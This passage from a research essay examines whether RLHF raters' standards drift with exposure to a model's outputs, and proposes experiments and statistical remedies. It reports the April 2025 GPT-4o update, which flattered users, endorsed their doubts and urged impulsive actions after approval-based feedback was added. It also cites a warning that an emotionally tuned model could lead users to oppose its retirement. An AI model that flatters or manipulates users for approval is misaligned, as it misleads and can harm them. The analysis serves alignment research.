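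*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the closest match to reward model labels. In that study, people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability on repeated pairs of responses, but its annotators rated how similar the two responses were, not which was better.

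Raters with fixed standards could produce all these figures. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of picking answer A over answer B each time she sees them. She gives the same verdict twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, the rate in the chatbot study. If her standards then move and her chance of picking A falls to 70%, her consistency drops only to 62%. But she now switches from A to B 24% of the time and from B to A only 14% of the time. That difference is more revealing than the consistency rate, which combines both kinds of switch.

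Majority votes are steadier than individual raters' labels. In the hate speech study, the majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of items. Voting cancels random changes in single raters, but not a shift that the whole team shares. After such a shift, annotators would agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* found this pattern in about 9% of its items. With 16 annotators, some items would fit the pattern by chance, and the researchers tried but failed to confirm what their patterns mean.

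*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 25 annotators spent a week marking which of 20 social influence techniques appeared in 30 AI-generated dialogues. They then spent two weeks labelling about 175 more dialogues before labelling the first 30 again from scratch. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but on average only 65% of the labels for a technique were kept. Annotators used the label "Labeling" 46.4% more often and "Liking" 25.2% less often. They also became more certain of their answers, and several said in interviews that their ratings had grown more extreme.

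After a month of labelling, the annotators therefore labelled the same 30 dialogues in systematically different ways. Practice in applying the definitions could explain the changes, as could the calibration session they attended after the first round. No comparison group relabelled the dialogues without doing the work in between. The annotators were also identifying techniques, not judging quality, so a changed label could be a corrected mistake.

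Markiewicz and colleagues think the annotators became more competent, partly because language models did slightly better with the later labels. One model's overlap with the test labels rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect, when its 30 labelled examples came from the later set. But the test labels came from the same annotators' main round, after the calibration session, so the later examples may fit them better only because the annotators had settled into the same habits by then. A reward model can look accurate for the same reason when the labels used to test it reflect the same drift in its raters' standards.

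### Labels with no settled preference behind them

A repeated label can also change because the rater never had a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort labels into four kinds:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no view, who responds because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is one she puts together on the spot from whatever seems relevant.
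- A *measurement artefact* comes from a confusing task or careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* tends to hold over time and across different wordings.

Their tests measure consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of two answers, or compare items that involve the same value. These checks would miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

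Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two tests to existing data, including PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. When the same person scored two near-identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale 19.9% of the time. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, answer and model were identical. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

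The 44 cases are in the sample because their scores differed, so they don't show how often annotators give labels without having a preference. The classification also depends on the researchers' opinion about whether anyone could have a stable view of the content. An annotator's score for a greeting might depend on what she had just read, as in the contrast experiments, in which case her scale would be unstable.

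In PluriHarms, the second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

These inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Annotators with above-median consistency rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that figure may reflect the smaller number of votes, since removing any annotators would flip some close votes. The link between consistency and harsher ratings could also come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.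 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

The filtering result mainly suggests that staffing changes could be mistaken for rater drift. If a labelling company let its least consistent raters go between two refreshes, many majority labels could change even if no rater's standards had.

Unstable preferences might also be easier for a policy to shift. A rater who forms her judgments on the spot may think of fluency first after a morning of reading fluent, confident answers. If that happens every day, what comes to mind could keep shifting in the same direction.

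Part of this is arithmetic, since any shift in weights flips close calls most often. A shift that moves the gap between two answers by 0.5 lowers a 50% chance of preferring one of them to 38%, but a 95% chance only to 92%. None of these studies tested the stronger claim that exposure changes a rater's weights more where her preferences are unstable. There is a faint hint of this in Markiewicz's study, where the label "Liking" had one of the lowest survival rates, 40.8%, and the largest fall in use. But a label that annotators use less must have lost some of its earlier uses, so the two figures aren't independent. It is also possible that non-attitudes vary randomly from session to session and never build up in one direction.

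### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the first of its two published accounts of the update, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

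The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which is consistent with the experiments on reward models.

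Before the launch, the model generally did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. No test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' response. Over the following weekend it concluded that the model's behaviour was not good enough, and it restored the previous version.

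The episode shows that feedback from a model's users can push it towards winning approval, and that ordinary checks can miss this. It is weak evidence that users' standards changed. People may have enjoyed the flattery from the start, and the update lasted only a few days. OpenAI also made several changes to the model at once, and users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down may differ from those who don't. The withdrawal doesn't show that people tired of the flattery either, because neither the praise in the trial nor the later complaints show how the same person's opinion changed over time.

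The expert testers are the more relevant group here because they spend a lot of time with each new model and noticed something the measurements had missed. Long exposure may have made them more discerning. But they also knew OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour well and, unlike users in a live trial, were there to exercise judgement.

### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users posting under #keep4o called GPT-4o a companion and its successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". The reaction led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users.

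These users had spent months with one model's style and may have come to judge other models by it. If so, comparisons collected from them that month would have favoured the old style partly because it was familiar. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. That would be close to lock-in, because users would be defending the model that had shaped their preferences.

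The posts contain several other explanations. Of the 1,482 posts coded in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), about 27% showed signs of attachment to the model, and about 13% showed signs of dependence on it for work or other tasks. Some writers objected to losing the choice of model, or to losing it without warning. Someone who has built her work routine around one model has a reason to want it back even if her taste never changed.

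The answers had changed too, and some users thought they were worse. One user paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) complained that GPT-5 had hallucinated twice in a session and pretended to have read a story. The Japanese and English comments covered in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) include grief over a lost friend and complaints about weak reasoning. A larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted 57,419 posts by theme. Users' experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in the company and its response together accounted for 30.2%.

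People also chose whether to post, and users who had never liked GPT-4o had little reason to join a campaign to save it. Many of those who did join may have liked it from the first day. To tell whether they acquired the taste through use, researchers would need the same people's judgements of the same answers from when they first used the model. Without those, the campaign shows that many people were attached to a style, but not that using the model led them to prefer it.

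### Chatbot vocabulary and practised readers

People have also picked up chatbots' vocabulary in their own speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) examined more than a million hours of recordings and found an abrupt rise, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies". Speech is better evidence of this change than writing, because people may paste a chatbot's text into what they write.

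The researchers take this as a sign that people absorb the model's word choices, but note that it is hard to measure how much of the change ChatGPT caused. People also pick up words from one another, and the mix of speakers and topics in recordings can change. Even if the cause is clear, people don't necessarily reward the words they use, so a rater who says "delve" in conversation might still mark down an answer that uses it three times.

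Regular contact with AI writing can also make people better at noticing it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to tell human-written articles from AI-generated ones. Four annotators who never used language models, or never used them for writing, did little better than guessing. They identified 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabelled about half of the human ones as AI. Five who often used such models for writing identified 92.7% and mislabelled about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, although they received no feedback on their answers.

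The inexperienced readers treated any unusual or elaborate word as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words and phrases the models overuse. This knowledge mostly carried over to an unfamiliar model. Three of the four experienced readers who had never used Claude identified at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth, who relied more on vocabulary, identified 80% and mislabelled 30% of the human articles as AI-written. Another reader, who put too much weight on signs of informality, identified only 16.7% of the articles by OpenAI's newer o1-pro.

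The way the researchers recruited their experts limits what the study can show. One of the first five people they tested was nearly perfect and edited AI-generated text every day, so they recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. People who edit for a living may have been sharper readers before they ever encountered a chatbot. The study also compares two groups at one time and doesn't track anyone as they gain experience.

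A rater who recognises a style may also either like or dislike it. She might penalise a phrase because she has seen it a thousand times, or treat it as the house style her employer wants. The annotators in Markiewicz's study leaned towards the first reaction, and all five who were interviewed said they had become more critical of AI-generated text. The #keep4o users leaned the other way. In the small model of a drifting rater, $b$ would be negative for the annotators and positive for the #keep4o users. The difference may come from the setting, since annotators are there to find fault while users can stay with whichever model suits them.

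### What a developer's own records could add

Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to study consistency. Developers and labelling companies may well have this information, which would help test the rival explanations that public records cannot rule out.

| Rival explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|
| The answers changed | The full text of every pair, to find identical or very similar pairs judged months apart |
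| The instructions changed | The version of the guidelines in force for each label, and the dates of feedback and calibration sessions |
| The raters changed | A code for each rater, with start and leaving dates and a count of the answers read |
| Users chose their model | Random assignments from live trials, and the histories of users who left |

When a labelling team grows during a project, its newcomers can be compared with its veterans. If a newcomer and a veteran judge the same pair of answers in the same week, under the same instructions, the remaining differences between them are the veteran's experience and whatever made her stay in the job. A company that labels for two developers could also compare veterans who have done equal amounts of work on different models. Both groups would have had similar practice, so if each favoured its own model's style, that would be easier to attribute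 to exposure, especially if the company had assigned people to projects at random.

In OpenAI's live trial, some users tried the sycophantic update early and so had it for more days than everyone else. After the withdrawal, both groups went back to the same earlier version. If OpenAI chose the early users at random, a later difference between the groups would point to a lasting effect of the extra days. Thumbs-up rates alone would not distinguish leniency from changes in taste, but OpenAI also collects side-by-side preferences in such trials, and those would. Its second account reports no such comparison between the groups.

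Even complete logs would not record what raters read outside work. A newcomer may have used the same company's chatbot at home for a year, and if its vocabulary has entered ordinary speech, even raters who have never used it have encountered some of its style. A comparison between veterans and newcomers would then underestimate how much the model has changed both groups.

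## How drift can be detected and limited at a refresh

Labelling records rarely separate a rater's exposure to the policy from her experience on the job, because both increase with every answer she reads. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people to read different models' answers.

### An experiment that would isolate the policy's effect

A labelling company would recruit people who have had little contact with the policy and assign each of them at random to one of three groups for, say, six weeks:

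- One group compares pairs of the current policy's answers, as in ordinary labelling.
- Another does the same job on a different model's answers, with the same prompts, guidelines and hours.
- The last group does no rating work but receives a fee for coming back.

Every rater judges the same anchor pairs before and after the six weeks, without knowing which model wrote the answers. Most pairs should set a more accurate answer against a more confident one. Raters should also say separately which answer is more accurate, to show where they misjudge accuracy.

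The figures below are invented. They give the share of verdicts that went to the confident, slightly less accurate answer.

| Group | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy's answers | 40% | 52% | +12 |
| Different model's answers | 41% | 46% | +5 |
| No rating work | 40% | 42% | +2 |

A before-and-after comparison of the policy's own raters would show a change of 12 points. Subtracting the change in another group gives a *difference-in-differences*. The policy's raters moved 7 points further than the other model's raters (12 − 5) and 10 points further than people who did no rating (12 − 2). The 3-point difference between those results comes from practice at rating and from reading large amounts of any chatbot's prose.

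Either 7 or 10 points is a defensible measure of policy-induced drift, depending on the baseline. If both models write confidently, the 7-point figure leaves out the drift they have in common. The 10-point figure includes that drift, but it also includes changes that any rating job would have produced. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 7 points correspond to an extra weight of about 0.28 on confidence, if the confident answer in each pair leads by 1 unit of confidence and the weight on accuracy hasn't changed.

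Such an experiment would need a fairly large team. If each rater judges 40 anchor pairs each time, and the true changes vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference takes about 70 raters per group. The company should also assign individuals rather than whole teams, because people who work under the same conditions may shift together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, and provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

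Varying how much people read would also be useful. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock rhetorical contrast in research papers, reports that one annotator found the construction more annoying the more often she saw it. It proposes varying how many examples annotators see before the items that count. Doing this with raters would show whether their standards move steadily with exposure or change early and then level off.

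No published study appears to have followed the same raters through real refreshes and compared them with an unexposed group. The two-wave study by Zhang and colleagues repeated a control item, but everyone in it read AI-generated ideas. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later study could give different groups ideas chosen to fit the first ratings, to go against them, or without using them. That design would still lack a group that read no AI ideas. Annotation experiments with control groups do exist. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), some crowdworkers labelled with a language model's suggestions and others without, but those who had suggestions saw suggested labels rather than weeks of a model's answers.

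### Cheaper checks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotator drift. This leaves open what a developer should compare, and each possible comparison misses something different.

Giving raters the same anchor items again shows how much each rater has changed, whatever the cause. The main difficulty is that a rater who remembers her January verdict may repeat it in June, which would make her standards look steadier than they are. Hiding the anchors among ordinary work and retiring each one after two or three uses should help.

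The choice of anchors involves a trade-off between consistent verdicts and sensitivity to drift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where people had called one answer "much better", because verdicts on the closer pairs were too inconsistent. That filter would remove the most useful pairs for detecting drift. If raters pick one answer with probability $p$, the information a verdict carries about a change in weights is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A pair that splits raters 90 to 10 is therefore only 36% as informative as an otherwise similar pair that splits them evenly. A developer needs many verdicts on close pairs, because any single verdict is weak evidence.

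Anchors can change too. Researchers in educational testing write about both *rater drift* and *item drift*, in which a test question becomes easier or harder over the years. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* simulates tests in which about half of the tasks meant to link two rounds have shifted in this way. Similarly, an anchor answer about current tax rules can become wrong when the rules change, and a rater who marks it down for that reason hasn't drifted.

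A developer can also have current raters relabel old pairs. This measures how the team as a whole has changed, including through staff turnover, and if different people do the relabelling, they won't remember the original labels. But the new labels may also differ because the guidelines have changed since the pairs were first labelled, or because the old answers look worse beside the newer ones that raters now read all day.

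The developer must also draw the pairs at random. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of favouring the hedged answer in every pair, and the developer relabels only pairs where the hedged answer won in January. The hedged answer's win rate in those pairs will fall from 100% to about 60%, even if the raters' standards haven't changed.

The developer can compare the regular raters with a panel of raters who haven't seen the policy's answers. If both groups judge the same pairs on the same date under the same guidelines, a change in the world since January affects both. But the panel's members are less practised and may use chatbots at home, so the gap between the two groups is only a rough measure of drift. Training the panel on human-written answers would narrow the gap in skill without exposing its members to the policy. The developer would have to replace panel members regularly, since every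 session exposes them a little more.

Items with verifiable answers show whether raters are making more mistakes. The wrong answer should sound confident in half of these items and hedged in the other half. If a rater begins to accept more wrong answers only when they sound confident, tone is affecting her judgement of facts. A general loss of accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has shifted her standards, because raters' accuracy can change without a language model. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines 2,571 crowdworkers who labelled simple photographs, with no language model involved. They averaged 94.9% accuracy, but some workers' accuracy changed considerably within a single session of 200 images. This check also can't detect a change in which style raters prefer when two answers are equally correct.

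To test raters' taste in style, a developer can have them judge each pair of answers twice, once as written and once with both answers rewritten in a neutral style. If the more confident answer wins 55% of the time as written and 45% after rewriting, its style adds about 10 percentage points. A rise in that difference across refreshes would suggest that raters are giving style more weight. The rewriting must preserve the content, which is hard with hedges because "probably" can accurately describe the evidence. A language model will probably do the rewriting, and the style it produces as neutral may be the house style that raters have grown used to.

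Neutral rewrites and fixed anchors also cover only the habits that the developer thought to include. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, correcting a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for long answers, can push training towards another. The paper proves that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish a successful correction from such a substitution, even for someone who knows the true reward. It proposes testing on answers from the newly trained policy while tracking several biases at once. The developer should therefore add some pairs from the current policy to the anchor set at each refresh and keep enough old pairs for comparison.

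### Statistical methods that allow for change

Some researchers adjust the training method so that it no longer assumes fixed preferences. *Non-stationary direct preference optimisation*, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, gives recent comparisons more influence than old ones. A comparison from time step $t$ gets the weight

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, which they used in two of their three language-model tests, a comparison counts half as much as one made about 14 steps later. The method needs a date for every label. Its theoretical guarantee also assumes a known limit on the total drift and a minimum number of labels at every step. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Standard methods need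 4 times as many when preferences are fixed.

Son and colleagues simulated all the drift in their experiments. In one experiment, they used one reward model to label the earlier comparisons and another to label the later ones. When the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, the new method's accuracy was as much as 20% higher than that of ordinary direct preference optimisation. The two methods did about equally well when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when there was no drift. A shift in the weight on confidence from 0.2 to 0.4 would reverse far fewer than 70% of verdicts, so a developer facing ordinary rater drift might gain little from the new method.

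The method also treats the latest preferences as the ones to satisfy. This is reasonable for the changes Son and colleagues consider, which come from new information or a changing population or culture. But if the policy caused the change, discounting the old labels passes the drift on to the next policy faster.

*PEARL* (2026) addresses a case closer to a mixed labelling team, where only some people's preferences change. In a simulation where 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds, PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method. The simulated users reversed by design, so the simulation did not test whether PEARL can identify what causes preferences to change.

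Differences in how people use a rating scale are easier to correct. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, starts from one reward model for everyone and converts its score $r$ into a prediction of what rater $j$ will say:

$$s = \alpha_j r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ captures how lenient rater $j$ is, and the slope $\alpha_j$ captures how widely she spreads her scores. PEBS estimates both from her past ratings, then pulls them towards the average for all raters, more strongly when she has given few ratings. On PRISM, with 1,394 people, this lowered the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.52 to 23.33 points on a 100-point scale. Correcting only the offsets lowered it by 7.46%.

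The correction doesn't change predictions for pairwise comparisons. As long as $\alpha_j$ is positive, the answer with the higher reward keeps the higher predicted score, and Raj proves that accuracy on pairs must stay the same. It was 68.34% both before and after the correction. The method can therefore remove a leniency shift from ratings but can't repair a weight shift. A smaller slope might mean that a rater has come to care more about confidence, so her scores follow the shared reward model less closely, or that she has stopped paying attention.

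PEBS also treats each person's slope and offset as constant. A test that fitted them to earlier ratings and predicted later ones still showed a 7.55% improvement, which suggests that they were fairly stable. But these people gave only 6 to 144 ratings each, far fewer than a working rater does. Educational testing has models that don't assume raters stay constant. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* tracks how strict each examiner is over time. Severity is leniency with the sign reversed, so this model doesn't adjust the weights either.

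Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a different cause of drift. They suspect that the stress of labeling distressing material for long periods may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. If stress affects 20% of labels and raises the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points on those labels, the average chance across all labels rises by $0.2 \times 15 = 3$ points.

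The paper has no data on raters yet. Testing its most direct prediction, that the preference grows with cumulative exposure to such content, requires records that only developers and labelling companies hold. The planned pilot study would examine the answers of three versions of one open model to 200 prompts. It could show whether the paper's measures of emotional style are reliable, but not why a model has that style.

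The proposed analysis of labels could also hide policy-induced drift. Labels that looked stable after adjusting for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes would count as evidence against the stress hypothesis. Those adjustments make sense when testing for the effects of stress, but drift caused by the policy tends to move with the model version, so adjusting for version would remove some of the drift a developer wants to detect.

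None of these methods can tell policy-induced drift from other drift, and a more elaborate model fitted to ordinary records would face the same obstacle. Suppose a rater's weight on confidence after $t$ weeks is

$$w_0 + \lambda t + \kappa E$$

where $E$ is the number of the policy's answers she has read, $\kappa$ is the effect of each one, and $\lambda$ is the weekly effect of everything else. If she reads 500 answers a week, her weight rises by $\lambda + 500\kappa$ each week. A weekly rise of 0.02 could come entirely from other causes, or entirely from the policy at 0.00004 per answer, and more data from her would never settle it. The developer needs raters who read different amounts in the same weeks for reasons unrelated to their taste, which is what random assignment provides.

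### What each remedy gives up

We can use the small model of a drifting rater to roughly compare some remedies. As before, the rater starts with a weight of 0.2 on style and grows to like what she reads ($b = 0.5$, $g = 1$, $r = 0.5$). The last column gives the style weight the reward model eventually learns.

| Remedy | Weight on style |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Newcomers replace a fifth of the team before each refresh | 0.30 |
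| The first labels keep half the influence in every refit | 0.27 |
| Half of what raters read comes from sources without the style | 0.27 |
| Newcomers replace half of the team before each refresh | 0.24 |

All these remedies pull the weight back towards 0.2, whether or not 0.2 was the better standard. They also do this when raters tire of a style. With $b = -0.5$, the weight settles at 0.133 if the developer does nothing and at 0.15 if newcomers replace a fifth of the team at each refresh, so rotation partly restores a mannerism that experienced raters had marked down. The penalty on induced shifts that Carroll and colleagues proposed for recommenders has a similar defect, since they accept that it will also penalise some safe policies.

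Rotating raters takes training time and makes ratings less consistent. *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, which concerns people who score plots of lawn grass, notes that new raters need time to become consistent. Replacing half of a labelling team every few weeks would keep the team permanently in the calibration period that Lambert describes. Rotation also discards what departing raters have learned, such as how to recognise a bug that newcomers miss. A developer could limit this loss by rotating the raters who judge tone and keeping those who check code or medical facts.

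Keeping old labels in the mix requires no new labeling, because the developer already has them. However, their share of the influence has to stay fixed, and simple pooling doesn't ensure that. The drawback is that the reward model learns more slowly about kinds of answer the early policy never wrote. If raters accepted a certain error in January and have since learned to catch it, the old labels still train the reward model to reward it. Son's method instead discounts the old labels, so a developer choosing between the two is in effect guessing whether the raters have learned something or drifted.

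A developer can limit raters' exposure to one model by also giving them other text to read, such as answers from rival models or from people. Labels on those answers do less to correct the current policy, so the developer has to pay for more labels or accept fewer useful ones. This remedy fails if the rival models write in the same style. Raters also learn a model's recurring faults more slowly when they see it less often. For example, a rater who sees a model twice a week instead of every day may not notice that it invents page numbers when it cites books.

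Written criteria are the least disruptive remedy, but there is little evidence that they would keep standards steady. In Levari's study, participants' standards shifted even after they were told to be consistent. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a score built from each participant's stated priorities strongly predicted her overall rating of the control idea. But that score also included her ratings of the idea's separate qualities, so it might have predicted well even if the stated priorities meant little.

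How criteria are worded may matter more than whether they exist. Some lawn grass raters have used a standard based on ideal growing conditions, and others have used one based on actual conditions. The first group should be consistent all year, while the second may become stricter or more lenient with the season. Similarly, a rater who compares answers with the best one a knowledgeable person could write has less reason to adjust as the model changes than one who compares them with what models usually produce. Criteria take time to write and revise, though, and they exclude any quality nobody has listed. A rater who discovers that a question is often the best reply to a vague request can't reward one if the criteria require her to prefer complete answers.

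Outcome checks replace some of the raters' judgement with a record of what happened next, such as whether the code ran in use or a forecast came true. Where such records exist, they protect factual learning better than the other remedies, because a rater who has learned to spot real errors will agree with the outcomes more often. Outcome checks are slow and sometimes expensive, and many answers have no measurable outcome. Giving the checks too much influence would discard what raters have learned about qualities the outcomes don't record, for example that a model's correct explanations are condescending to beginners. Outcomes that depend on users' approval, such as whether they come back, are a poor substitute, because users also read the policy's answers and their standards may have moved in the same direction.
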